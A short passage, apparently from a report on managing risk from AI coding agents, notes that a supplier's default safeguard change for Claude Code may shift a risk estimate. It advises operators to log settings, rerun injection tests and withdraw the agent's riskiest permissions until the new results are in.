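Some of these changes come from the supplier. Anthropic made its automatic safeguard the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026, which could lower s even if a firm changed nothing itself. A later update could also raise it. The operator should record the version and settings it uses each day and rerun its injection tests whenever they change. Until it has the new results, it can keep the loss limit valid by withdrawing the agent's riskiest permissions.
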